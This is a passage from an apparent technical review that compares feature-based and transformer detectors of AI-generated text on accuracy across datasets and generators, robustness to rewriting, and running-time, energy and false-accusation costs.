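The third detector is a convolutional network that reads the words themselves, whereas NEULIF uses a list of hand-crafted features. The network represents each of 30,000 words as a vector of 128 numbers and passes filters two, three, four and five words wide over the first 256 words of the text. Each filter keeps only its strongest response. For example, a filter might learn to respond to "it is important to", and its output would then indicate whether a similar phrase occurred, but not where. The word vectors account for 3.84 million of the network's roughly 4.2 million parameters. The model is small, but like the transformers it learns its own features.

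RoBERTa is the last. The table gives the AUROC of each:

| Detector | HC3 to HC3 | ELI5 to ELI5 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 22 features | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.783 | 0.634 |
| XGBoost, 60+ features | 0.9996 | 0.997 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Convolutional network on words | 0.9995 | 0.998 | 0.830 | 0.843 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | 0.9998 | 0.974 | 0.966 |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the XGBoost detector, the convolutional network and RoBERTa score about the same. XGBoost and the convolutional network score slightly higher than RoBERTa on HC3, so Baidya and colleagues' statement that the transformers "dominate all other families" doesn't hold in these tests. But HC3 and ELI5 are easy, and every detector scores too close to 1 for these tests to rank them.

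The gap between the two families widens when they are tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on. When trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, XGBoost rates a random human text as more likely to be machine-written than a random machine text about 14 times in 100, and RoBERTa does so fewer than three times. In the other direction, XGBoost makes this error nearly three times as often as RoBERTa. The paper's summary gives the loss from changing datasets as 5 to 30 points for every family. That range overstates the loss for RoBERTa, whose AUROC fell by 2.5 and 3.4 points, and slightly understates it for the small random forest, which lost 33 points at worst.

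For tree models, nearly all of the improvement from the first row to the second comes from the features rather than XGBoost. A random forest using the longer list scored 0.856 and 0.885 when tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on, close to XGBoost. Logistic regression did not benefit in these tests, and its score when trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5 fell from 0.741 with 22 features to 0.673 with more than 60. Baidya and colleagues attribute the gain to variation in perplexity, arguing that uniform fluency is typical of both ChatGPT and Mistral. That is plausible, but the longer list also added readability formulas, parts of speech and stock phrases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity variation.

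### Perplexity by itself, and asking a chatbot

Baidya and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small alone as a detector, with no training and no other features. It ranked texts by perplexity and treated the lowest as the most machine-like. Its AUROC was 0.910 on HC3 and 0.907 on ELI5. On unfamiliar text, the full XGBoost detector, which has perplexity among its inputs, scored 0.904 and 0.863. Its sixty extra features and 400 trees helped a great deal on text like its training data but made it worse than perplexity alone on unfamiliar text, presumably because the trees had fitted one generator's patterns. The larger GPT-2 XL did a little better on ELI5 (0.931) and a little worse on HC3 (0.892), so using a bigger model to compute perplexity doesn't reliably help.

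A variant that subtracts a small model's log-probability for the text from a larger model's did much worse. It scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on HC3 and at most 0.76 on ELI5.

Prompting a chatbot to judge the text also requires no training. Models with under two billion parameters performed at about chance. GPT-4o-mini, which had to score each text on seven aspects such as hedging and personal voice, reached 0.847 on HC3 and 0.909 on ELI5. Showing the models labelled examples first generally made them worse, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.669 to 0.315 on HC3, well below chance. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-2-13B to 0.878 and 0.898, but on only 30 texts per collection, too few to be reliable. None of these models came near the fine-tuned RoBERTa, but they are all old by now, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

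### When the ranking holds and the verdict fails

At the default threshold of 0.5, the XGBoost detector classified 99.3% of HC3's test answers correctly, the convolutional network 99.2%, and RoBERTa 96.8%. RoBERTa made over four times as many errors as XGBoost.

RoBERTa's mistakes on HC3 were almost all false positives. It gave every machine answer a score of practically 1. Half the test texts are human, so an accuracy of 96.8% with no misses means that it flagged about 6.4% of the human answers. Their average score, 0.064, is consistent with this. Nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1, so the average human score approximates the false positive rate.

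On ELI5, RoBERTa trained on HC3 kept its AUROC of 0.974, but its accuracy fell to 80% and the average score it gave human answers rose to 0.405. By the same arithmetic, it flagged about four in ten of the Reddit users' answers as AI-generated. DeBERTa did worse, with the 57% accuracy already described.

XGBoost, also trained on HC3, mostly erred by missing machine-written text. Its accuracy on ELI5 was 73%, below RoBERTa's 80%, but it gave human answers an average score of only 0.067. No more than about 13% of them can have scored above 0.5, because a larger share would have raised the average. Given the 73% accuracy, XGBoost must have caught somewhere between 45% and 59% of Mistral's answers. The word-based network shows a similar pattern. The accuracy figures don't show this difference between the detectors, but it matters in practice. On new material, a teacher using RoBERTa would accuse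 a lot of honest students, while one using XGBoost would miss about half of the machine-written work.

Why did RoBERTa turn on human writers from the very forum that supplied most of its human training texts? Baidya and colleagues put DeBERTa's collapse down to overfitting to HC3's formal register, which is hard to square with the amount of Reddit in it. The stray spaces offer another explanation. The benchmark has three more transformers: BERT, DistilBERT (a compressed BERT with 66 million parameters) and ELECTRA, a relative of BERT that learned by spotting replaced words. These three split punctuation from words before they look up any tokens, so "sellers ." and "sellers." come out identical. RoBERTa and DeBERTa record the space. The table covers all five after training on HC3:

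| Detector | Registers a space before punctuation | Average human score on HC3 | Average human score on ELI5 | Accuracy on ELI5 | AUROC on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | No | 0.10 | 0.13 | 88% | 0.958 |
| ELECTRA | No | 0.27 | 0.28 | 85% | 0.960 |
| BERT | No | 0.19 | 0.23 | 84% | 0.949 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 0.06 | 0.41 | 80% | 0.974 |
| DeBERTa | Yes | 0.22 | 0.85 | 57% | 0.876 |

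Scores on human text hardly changed for the three detectors that can't register the stray spaces, but rose sharply for the two that can. If the benchmark's copy of HC3 kept those spaces, RoBERTa and DeBERTa could have learned to treat them as a sign of human writing, which Reddit answers with normal spacing would lack. This is a conjecture from five models, and DeBERTa had a separate problem, since it was only 78% accurate on ELI5 even after training on ELI5. The paper concludes that all the transformers reach at least 0.994 when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but DeBERTa's scores include 0.991 and 0.953. Removing the stray spaces from HC3 and retraining the detectors would be an easy way to settle the question.

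Independent evidence indicates that detectors trained on HC3 rely on layout. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) tested the public RoBERTa detector released with HC3 on machine-written abstracts from the arXiv preprint archive. They changed only line breaks, double spaces, quotation marks and dashes to match the layout of the human abstracts. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the usual machine layout. Beyond the effect of the control, the human layout reversed 42% to 58% of the detector's correct verdicts. It barely affected RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing program.

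### Five generators the detectors had not met

Baidya and colleagues had five other models (TinyLlama, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B) each write 200 answers to questions from each collection. This was meant to separate the effect of changing the generator from that of changing the questions. The five transformer detectors, trained only on ChatGPT's answers, then had to tell the new answers from human ones.

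The change barely affected RoBERTa on HC3's questions, where its AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five generators. On ELI5's questions, its AUROC fell to 0.858 for the smallest Qwen model, and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of Qwen's answers would also flag 41% of the human ones. ELECTRA did best on ELI5, at 0.910 to 0.968, while DeBERTa was close to guessing, at 0.499 to 0.607. Baidya and colleagues conclude that subject matter is the main obstacle and the generator a lesser one. The results fit that conclusion, but a change of collection also changes the formatting of the human texts.

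This test included none of the feature-based classifiers. The closest it came to a small model was a set of classical classifiers on *sentence embeddings*, in which a ready-made transformer turns each text into 384 numbers and a simple model separates the classes. These were trained on text from one of the five generators and tested on the others. A support vector machine scored between 0.818 and 0.941 on generators it had not trained on. A random forest trained on TinyLlama scored perfectly on TinyLlama and 0.812 on Llama-3.1. When RoBERTa was trained on ChatGPT text and tested on other generators, its score dropped much less, though it had also trained on far more text.

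Baidya and colleagues measured how far each generator's answers lay from those of ChatGPT, the training generator, in DeBERTa's internal representation. If anything, performance dropped more on generators closer to ChatGPT. The Qwen models were the closest and caused the largest drops. Baidya and colleagues suggest that detectors confuse generators that are close together in this representation, but only one of their six correlations is statistically significant, and most of the drops are under five points. The result is surprising and should be repeated with more generators.

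All five generators are open models from 2023 and 2024 with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Baidya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test frontier models.

### Two rounds of rewriting

For the last experiment they took 200 machine answers from each collection and had the smallest Qwen model rewrite them. The light version varied sentence length, used a more casual tone and avoided formulaic structure. The heavy version started from the light one, stripped out numbered lists and formal transitions, and added conversational imperfections, with minor grammatical slips allowed. Detectors trained on HC3 then scored the results against 200 human texts that stayed the same throughout. The paper describes the samples as ChatGPT's in both collections, although Mistral wrote the machine half of ELI5, so the HC3 results are the clearer ones:

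| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, light rewriting | AUROC, heavy rewriting | Detection rate after heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 | 91% |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 91% |
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 87% |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 | 89% |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 | 68% |

Light rewriting left detectors at least as accurate as before in nine of the ten combinations of detector and collection. Baidya and colleagues state that this held "without exception", but DistilBERT's AUROC on HC3 fell from 0.990 to 0.951, and its detection rate from 99.5% to 89.5%. They think the rewriting model adds its own patterns to ChatGPT's, and the rewritten text is still machine text. On HC3, DeBERTa scored slightly higher after heavy rewriting than before, though they name RoBERTa, which lost 0.028, as the most resistant.

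ELECTRA still caught 89% of the heavily rewritten answers, but its average score for the human texts was 0.41, so it also flagged around four in ten of those. RoBERTa caught 91% with about 8% false alarms, which is a far better result.

This experiment tested only transformers, so it doesn't show whether feature-based classifiers still work when a model is told to vary its sentence length, which is one of the things they measure. Baidya and colleagues' closest test was of the word-based network, whose scores dropped steeply as they mixed more human text into machine text. But mixing in human text is a different change from rewriting, and the test concerns word patterns, not stylistic features. The rewriting model was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have lowered detection scores further.

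### Other comparisons on shared texts

In the poster *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, which shares its title with the survey, Aditi Jha, a student at the College of Wooster, reports a smaller comparison on 10,000 texts from varied sources, half of them written by humans. RoBERTa classified 92.5% correctly, compared with 77% to 85% for classical models using stylistic features and 76% to 80% for models using TF-IDF word weights. The best feature-based model made twice as many errors as RoBERTa.

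Jha also gave classical models the same tokens as the transformers, to test whether the transformers' advantage came from their vocabulary. The transformers still did better, and Jha concludes that architecture matters more than tokenization. When Baidya and colleagues trained and tested on HC3, the gap appeared only in the third decimal place. It was probably wider in Jha's test because the texts were harder, as RoBERTa's lower score indicates. Jha didn't test any detector on a new collection, and the poster lists this as a limitation.

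Tisha, Banu and colleagues (2026), in *Binary-Class AI-Generated Content Detection Through Comprehensive Feature Engineering*, report the opposite ranking. They computed 2,537 features for each of 1,367 academic, news, essay and creative texts: 33 hand-crafted features, 2,000 word weights, 500 weights for short sequences of letters, and four that mark the type of text. They kept the 800 features most strongly associated with the label, as measured by a chi-squared test. A support vector machine trained on these was 73.7% accurate, compared with 68.3% for a small neural network and 50.7% for DistilBERT. They take this as evidence that well-made features can beat complex models.

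The DistilBERT result doesn't show what the architecture can do, because it comes from a single failed run. The model caught two of the 137 machine texts in the test, a recall of 1.5%, and labeled everything else human. It either failed to train or had a badly placed threshold. The training set had only 1,093 texts, and fine-tuning with so little data can go wrong. In Baidya and colleagues' benchmark, the same model was 95% accurate on HC3.

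The winning score may also be inflated. The support vector machine was 51.8% accurate with all 2,537 features and 49.3% with only the 33 hand-crafted ones, both about chance. Selecting 800 features raised its accuracy to 74.5%. When there are more features than texts, some will match the labels by luck, and if the test texts were used in the selection, that luck carries over into the test score. Tisha and colleagues don't say whether they chose the features from the training texts alone. If they did, a 23-point gain would be remarkable. If they didn't, much of the 74.5% comes from luck, as does much of the similar figure from their five-fold cross-validation. The collection also looks strange, because its texts average 140 words and 25.6 sentences, or five to six words per sentence, even though it includes academic papers.

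In a third comparison that favored features, Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, none of which depends on which words a text uses, and compared it with a fine-tuned DeBERTa on ten sets of scientific texts. The logistic regression had the higher macro F1 on nine of the ten. On three sets of arXiv abstracts, it scored 0.951 to 0.997 and DeBERTa scored 0.769 to 0.824.

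On those three sets, the features were measuring layout. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine-generated ones were single blocks of text. In one set, checking for a double space correctly classified 99% of the abstracts. After Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting, the features' scores fell to between 0.729 and 0.752.

On the other seven sets, formatting made almost no difference, and the features still beat DeBERTa on six. On computer science abstracts, the features scored 0.940 and DeBERTa 0.781. A TF-IDF model, which only weighs words, scored 0.999 there, so the texts were almost perfectly separable and a transformer that reads every word should have done at least as well. Macro F1 depends on the threshold, and in Baidya and colleagues' tests DeBERTa still ranked texts fairly well when it classified them poorly. A misplaced threshold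 could explain much of the shortfall here, and calculating AUROC for the same runs would show whether it does.

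## What it costs to check one text

Detectors have to run on school computers or on millions of web posts, so the amount of computation they need can decide which kind to use. A transformer does about 20,000 times as much arithmetic as the model in a feature-based classifier, but computing the features takes enough time to remove most of that advantage. On a graphics processor (GPU), a transformer can even process a large batch of essays faster than a feature-based classifier.

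### The arithmetic inside the models

Take an essay of 400 words, which fills RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens. The usual unit of cost is the *multiply-add*: multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. RoBERTa-base, the standard-sized version, represents each token as 768 numbers. Converting one such vector into another through a full grid of weights takes 768 × 768 = 589,824 multiply-adds, and doing this for all 512 tokens takes about 302 million. Each layer performs these steps:

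| Step in one layer | Calculation | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Make three working vectors for each token | 3 × 302 million | 0.91 billion |
| Compare every token with every token | 512 × 512 × 768 | 0.20 billion |
| Form the weighted sums | 512 × 512 × 768 | 0.20 billion |
| Convert the sums | 1 × 302 million | 0.30 billion |
| Expand each vector to 3,072 numbers and shrink it again | 2 × 512 × 768 × 3,072 | 2.42 billion |
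| Total | | 4.03 billion |

The twelve layers take about 48 billion operations. The two steps that involve every pair of tokens make up only a tenth of these, but their share grows with the length of the text.

NEULIF's 68-feature network uses each weight in its dense layers and output unit once per essay, which takes 2,203,712 multiply-adds. The convolution reuses its weights at every position, so it takes 128 filters × 66 positions × 3 weights = 25,344, and rescaling its outputs takes 8,448 more. The total is 2,237,504, and 48.3 billion is roughly 21,600 times that.

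### What the count leaves out

NEULIF's network can't run until spaCy has analysed the essay. NEULIF uses spaCy's small English model, *en_core_web_sm*, which by default tags and parses the text, reduces words to their dictionary forms and looks for names. A detector could skip the search for names, but it needs the tagger and the parser.

spaCy's developers don't publish a speed for the small model, but their *Facts & Figures* page gives 10,014 words per second for the large model of the same type on an unspecified CPU. At that speed, a 400-word essay takes about 40 milliseconds. The small model has no table of word vectors and is probably at least as fast.

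The classifier itself takes almost no time. *MoSEs* (2025) describes a detector that sets its threshold according to the style of the text and uses a small classifier for the final decision. It reports 0.06 ms for the version with logistic regression and 1.04 ms for the one with XGBoost. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes a detector of watermarks, which are statistical patterns that some generators deliberately leave in their output. The detector takes 0.8 to 3.2 seconds per passage, and XGBoost accounts for at most 6% of that.

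*To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain* (2020) measured RoBERTa-base at 323 ms per text on an Intel Xeon E5-2698 v4 server processor, with a maximum length of 512 tokens. That is about eight times spaCy's 40 ms. Aityan and colleagues report that NEULIF's whole process, including extracting the features, typically takes under 100 ms on a "standard CPU", which would make it at least three times as fast as RoBERTa. They don't name the processor or give the length of the texts, so the comparison is rough.

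CPU times for transformers also vary a lot between tests. *Benchmarking On-Device Machine Learning on Apple Silicon with MLX* (2025) reports that RoBERTa-base took 1,051 ms to process 500 characters, about a fifth of the essay, on the CPU of a machine with an NVIDIA A10 GPU. BERT, which is nearly the same size, took 187 ms for the same length, so something other than network size must have slowed RoBERTa down.

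A feature-based detector can also be slower than a transformer. *LFTK* reports about 10 seconds to compute its 220 features for a 1,000-word text on one core of a 2.3 GHz Intel Core i9, not counting spaCy. If the time is proportional to length, the 400-word essay would take about 4 seconds, 12 times as long as RoBERTa took on the Xeon. Much of that time is probably spent in unoptimised Python code, since most of the features are simple ratios of counts.

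*Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses RoBERTa to speed up the extraction of 96 features of style, such as passives and contractions, from very large collections of text. The team first wrote a program that applies hand-made rules to spaCy's output, and it ran 2.2 times as fast as an existing tagger on one CPU. They then trained RoBERTa to predict whether the rules would find each feature in a passage. On one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, the model processed 117,000 tokens per second, 56 times the speed of the existing tagger. Its predictions matched the rules closely, with a macro F1 of 0.97, but they show only whether a feature is present, while sentence-length statistics and similar measures need exact numbers. A detector built on these predictions would still have interpretable inputs, but it would need as much computation as a transformer detector.

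### Perplexity adds a second transformer

Adding perplexity to the features has much the same effect. GPT-2 Small, which Baidya and colleagues used for their longer feature list, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, like RoBERTa-base, so its layers need the same 48 billion multiply-adds for 512 tokens. GPT-2 also computes a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary at every position, which adds 512 × 768 × 50,257, or about 20 billion. The total is 68 billion, about 40% more than RoBERTa needs to classify the essay. Baidya and colleagues' detector needs somewhat less computation for long essays because of its 15-sentence limit.

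Detectors that rely entirely on perplexity usually use much larger models. *SV-Detect* (2026) compares several detectors on the same NVIDIA A100 GPU, using 64 texts that averaged 980 characters. RoBERTa-base took 7.2 ms and 0.33 GB of memory to score a text. One pass through a 2.65-billion-parameter model took 27.6 ms and 7.7 GB, and Fast-DetectGPT, which needs two passes, took 49.8 ms and 10.7 GB.

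*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) says that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT need a lot of computing resources because both make two passes and then use the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at each position, not only the one the writer chose. Newer methods still need a lot of memory. The training-free detector in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* uses 15.8 GB and takes 0.176 seconds per text on an RTX A6000.

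### A detector made from a compression program

*AIDetx* (Almeida, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) describes the fastest detector with published timings. It relies on a principle from file compression instead of hand-crafted features or a neural network: text takes fewer bits to store if a program can predict it well. The detector uses one table of counts from human texts and another from machine texts, each showing how often each character followed each sequence of eight characters. It calculates how many bits a new text would take under each table and chooses the class that needs fewer.

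The probability of the next character is

P = (count of this character after the sequence + 0.5) / (count of the sequence + 0.5 × 37)

where 37 is the number of characters in the alphabet: 26 letters, ten digits and the space. The 0.5 prevents a character from getting a probability of zero just because it never followed that sequence in training. Suppose the machine texts contain "delve in" 200 times, followed by "t" (as in "delve into") 190 times. The probability is 190.5/218.5, or 0.87, and storing the "t" costs −log₂ 0.87 = 0.2 bits. If the human texts contain the sequence four times, followed by "t" three times, the probability is 3.5/22.5 and the cost is 2.7 bits. The "t" therefore counts as evidence for a machine, and the detector adds up such costs over the whole text.

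AIDetx processed about 3 million characters per second on one core of an Intel Core i7-13700KF, a desktop processor. It was 97.6% accurate on HC3 and 99.6% accurate on a second collection of about 400,000 texts. Its F1 on HC3 was still 97.1% when the team reduced the alphabet to letters only, so the stray spaces in HC3 don't seem to explain the result. But the team tested each detector only on the collection it was trained on. AIDetx relies on counts of eight-character sequences, which largely reflect vocabulary, so its accuracy will probably drop on new subjects and generators.

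This speed requires more memory. The two tables took up 1.7 GB for HC3 and 4.0 GB for the larger collection. NEULIF's network file is 25 MB and its random forest file is 10.6 MB, while RoBERTa's 125 million weights take up about 500 MB at the usual four bytes each.

### A million essays

The table below scales the published speeds to a 400-word essay of 2,400 characters and to a million such essays. The time for the RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, comes from *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT and measured RoBERTa-base at 179,900 tokens per second on full 512-token inputs.

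| Method | Hardware | One essay | A million essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDetx | One core of an i7-13700KF | 0.8 ms | 14 minutes |
| RoBERTa-base | RTX 4090 GPU | 2.8 ms | 47 minutes |
| RoBERTa-base | Older P100 GPU | 16 ms | 4.5 hours |
| Tagging and parsing with spaCy's large model | Unnamed CPU | 40 ms | 11 hours |
| NEULIF, whole process | "Standard CPU" | Under 100 ms | Under 28 hours |
| RoBERTa-base | Xeon E5-2698 v4 CPU | 323 ms | 3.7 days |
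| LFTK's 220 features, without spaCy | One core of a 2.3 GHz Core i9 | 4 s | 46 days |

The GPU figures are times per essay when the GPU processes many essays at once. Feature extraction is easy to divide among processor cores, so a school with a few spare computers could shorten the CPU times for spaCy, NEULIF and LFTK considerably. A GPU speeds up spaCy less than it speeds up RoBERTa. It raises the speed of spaCy's large model only from 10,014 to 14,954 words per second, which would cut the 11 hours to about seven.

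If renting a computer with a GPU costs $1 an hour and one without costs $0.20, checking a million essays would cost about $0.80 with RoBERTa on the RTX 4090, $2.20 for the tagging and parsing alone, up to $5.60 with NEULIF, and $18 with RoBERTa on the Xeon. The rental prices are invented, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, each essay costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so the light detector's main advantage is that it needs no GPU.

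### Electricity

*An Energy-Based Comparative Analysis of Common Approaches to Text Classification* (Gultekin, Globo and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of the energy use of feature-based and transformer classifiers, made on legal texts. The study timed BERT, DistilBERT and two support vector machines on 100 documents from each of several collections. One support vector machine used only word counts, and the other added grammatical and semantic features from a commercial language-analysis program.

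Linguistic analysis was slow on long documents. For 100 US Supreme Court opinions, the support vector machine with linguistic features needed about 80 seconds and BERT needed 12. The support vector machine still used only about a seventh as much energy, presumably because BERT ran on a GPU, which draws more power. It was also better at sorting the opinions by subject, with an F1 of 0.79 against 0.68 for BERT. BERT was more accurate on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

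Gultekin and colleagues report some much larger ratios, with BERT using up to 3,765 times as much energy as word counts. These ratios probably include the energy used to start the model. BERT took about 11 seconds for 100 clauses from websites' terms of service and 12 for 100 long court opinions, so processing the text can't account for most of the time.

Zschache and Hartwig (2025), of the German Environment Agency, left start-up out of their measurements in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*. They used 378 public comments on choosing a site for nuclear waste, which officials had sorted into 14 subjects. They used half of the comments for training and half for testing, and repeated every experiment with ten different random splits. The small classifiers were logistic regression and XGBoost, which took as input word counts, weighted sequences of two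 or three characters, or sentence embeddings from a transformer of 278 million parameters. Eleven large language models received only instructions and a list of the subjects, with no examples.

| Classifier | Energy for 189 comments | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on character sequences | Under 0.01 Wh | 0.01 s | 41% |
| XGBoost on character sequences | Under 0.01 Wh | 0.01 s | 47% |
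| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.12 Wh | 1.6 s | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 5.6 Wh | 36 s | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 49 Wh | 164 s | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 70 billion parameters | 702 Wh | 2,543 s | 46% |

These figures come from NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At the same rates, a million comments would take about 0.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) with embeddings, 257 kWh with the larger Qwen and 3,700 kWh with the DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The comments were much shorter than a 400-word essay, so essays would take more energy.

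Zschache and Hartwig repeated the test on four public collections, and on each, at least one large model beat the best small classifier. On news topics, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was 88% accurate, compared with 83% for logistic regression on embeddings, but it used about 16,000 times as much energy.

The study didn't include a fine-tuned transformer, so the comparison doesn't settle the question for detectors. The closest substitute is the embedding model, which is about twice the size of RoBERTa. On the nuclear-waste comments, it gained ten points of accuracy but used at least 12 times as much energy as the lowest-energy methods. The energy figures for those methods are uncertain because the software sampled power every 15 seconds, while the classifiers finished in about a hundredth of a second. The software also estimated the CPU's consumption from its rated power, which tends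 to overstate it.

Zschache and Hartwig also found that on fixed hardware, running time predicts energy use well. For one H100, they estimate about 0.19 watt-hours per second of running time. This rule fits large language models better than small ones. For the embedding model, it predicts 0.31 Wh, while the measured value was 0.12 Wh. The rule can't be used to compare a CPU with a GPU, since in Gultekin and colleagues' experiments on court opinions, the slower method used far less energy.

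An RTX 4090 running at its rated maximum of 450 watts would use about 0.35 kWh to check a million essays in 47 minutes. A processor drawing 100 watts would use 1.1 kWh over the 11 hours spaCy would take to process the same essays. The feature-based detector could therefore use more electricity than the transformer, though the electricity would cost well under a dollar in either case.

### Making transformers cheaper

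*Distillation* trains a small network to reproduce a larger one's output probabilities, which carry more information than plain labels. DistilBERT keeps six of BERT's twelve layers, which halves the arithmetic to about 24 billion multiply-adds. Gultekin and colleagues found a smaller saving in energy. DistilBERT used 59% to 90% as much as BERT, probably because start-up accounted for much of the total. In Baidya and colleagues' benchmark, DistilBERT was 95% accurate as a detector on HC3.

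*Reduced precision* stores each weight in fewer bits. The usual format uses 32, and moving to 16 halves the memory. With 8 bits, the software scales each weight and rounds it to a whole number. If the weights run from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.3712 becomes 0.3712 × 127 = 47.1, which is stored as 47 and read back as 47/127, or 0.3701. Errors of this size usually change a classifier's scores very little, but a few texts near the threshold can get a different label. *SV-Detect* used 16 bits for its measurements, which is why RoBERTa-base fitted into 327 MB.

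*Batching*, or processing several texts together, saves the most time per text. A GPU can do thousands of multiplications at once, and a single short text uses only part of that capacity. In *SV-Detect*'s measurements, RoBERTa-base took 7.2 ms to check a text on its own, or about 139 texts per second. In batches of 16, it checked 1,295 per second, more than nine times as many. Batching doesn't help a teacher who checks one essay, but the wait is already too short to notice.

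Texts in a batch must have the same length, so standard software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which the network also has to process. When texts averaged 256 tokens and the software padded them to 512, RoBERTa's speed on the RTX 4090 fell from 179,900 to 89,900 real tokens per second. ModernBERT, which avoids padding, processed 147,300 per second on the same texts, but it was slower than RoBERTa on full-length inputs. On an H100, *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) reports 26% less time and 54% less memory than a Polish RoBERTa of the same class. Sorting texts by length before batching them would recover much of the lost speed without a new model.

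### A cheap filter before the transformer

Another way to save is to let a cheap detector examine every text and send only the suspicious ones to the transformer. The average cost per text is then

cost of the filter + share of texts sent on × cost of the transformer

If NEULIF filtered a million essays, 100,000 of them machine-written, its test error rates imply that it would send 96,300 machine essays and about 25,300 human ones to the transformer, or 12% of the total. Suppose the transformer catches 99% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human texts when tested on ordinary essays.

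| Arrangement | Essays the transformer reads | Machine essays missed | Human essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEULIF alone | 0 | 3,700 | 25,300 |
| Transformer alone | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| NEULIF, then transformer | 121,600 | 3,700 to 4,700 | 0 to 9,000 |

The filter doesn't send the transformer the 3,700 machine essays it misses, so the two-stage system misses about four times as many machine essays as the transformer alone. With a lower threshold, the filter would miss fewer machine essays and send more essays to the transformer, but NEULIF's published results don't show how many.

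The number of false accusations depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, the transformer would wrongly flag 1% of the 25,300 human essays that reach it, or about 250, compared with 9,000 when it is used alone. But if both detectors react to the same even, formal style, all 9,000 could be among the essays sent on, and the filter would prevent no false accusations. Running both detectors on a few thousand essays known to be human would show which case is closer to the truth.

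The time saved depends on the hardware. On a CPU, the filter takes 40 ms per essay and RoBERTa takes 323 ms for each of the 12% it still has to check, for an average of 79 ms. Running RoBERTa on every essay would take 90 hours, and filtering first cuts that to 22. On the RTX 4090, RoBERTa needs only 2.8 ms per essay, so a 40 ms filter would make the process much slower. A filter as fast as AIDetx could still save time there if it were accurate enough.

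### Costs that running time leaves out

A detector also needs fresh training texts as generators change. *SV-Detect*, which uses a logistic regression on a language model's internal states, warns that its detector may need recalibration as generators, prompts, editing tools and people's writing habits change. It recommends checking the detector on recent samples instead of retraining on a fixed schedule.

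This takes little computing time. AIDetx rebuilt its tables in 22 seconds for HC3 and 154 seconds for the larger collection. A training step takes a transformer roughly three times as much computation as classifying the same text, so at the RTX 4090's speed one pass over 16,000 essays would take two or three minutes. Small batches would make the pass several times slower. Computing NEULIF's features for the same essays would take about 11 minutes at spaCy's speed.

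Training texts are harder to get. A school can generate 8,000 machine essays in an afternoon, but it also needs 8,000 that it knows people wrote. Essays from before chatbots are safe to use, but their topics and writing habits may be dated. New essays must be written under supervision, and at an hour each, 8,000 would take 8,000 hours of writing. Both kinds of detector need these texts, though a small feature-based classifier may need fewer. The performance drops in Baidya and colleagues' cross-collection tests suggest that a small classifier trained on a single generator will need replacing sooner if its features fit that generator too closely.

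The staff time spent handling false accusations can far outweigh all other costs. If a teacher spends half an hour on each wrongly flagged essay, NEULIF's 25,300 false flags in the example take 12,650 hours, compared with 4,500 for the transformer's 9,000. That is a difference of more than 8,000 hours, while computing costs a few dollars. *SV-Detect* also lists harms that don't appear in any budget, such as unfair penalties for people whose style differs from the training texts and the policing of legitimate writing help. Where every flag leads to an investigation, a slightly lower false positive rate is worth more than any saving in running time.

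## 284 features tested on 30 language models

A school that buys a detector will soon receive essays from language models that didn't exist when the detector was trained. A feature-based classifier can detect these essays only if its features still distinguish human from AI-generated text. In June 2026, El Attar and colleagues tested this with 284 features, 30 language models and ten kinds of text.

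### Leaving generators and kinds of text out of training

They built on MAGE, a public collection with human texts from ten sources, including Reddit opinion posts, Yelp reviews, news reports, short stories and scientific papers. Language models generated the machine texts by continuing human texts from their first 30 words. The 30 generators form seven families: nine OPT models, six LLaMA, five FLAN-T5, three each from OpenAI and BigScience, and two each from GLM and EleutherAI. Most are from 2023 or earlier, though the team added a few newer ones, such as GLM-5.2.

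The features fall into eleven groups. The largest has 77 psycholinguistic measures, such as how concrete the words are and how early children learn them. Another has 58 measures of grammatical form, such as tense and number, and the lexical richness group has three.

The team trained a linear support vector machine on these features many times, varying the training data. To test it on an unseen generator family, they trained on six families and tested on the seventh, then repeated this for each family. They did the same with the ten kinds of text. In the hardest version, they left out one family and one kind of text together, which gives 70 combinations.

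| Training and test texts | Average AUROC | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All families and all kinds of text in both | 0.969 | 0.832 |
| One family in both | 0.985 | 0.741 |
| Test family left out of training | 0.957 | 0.624 |
| One kind of text in both | 0.986 | 0.903 |
| Test kind left out of training | 0.964 | 0.800 |
| Test family and test kind both left out | 0.951 | 0.602 |

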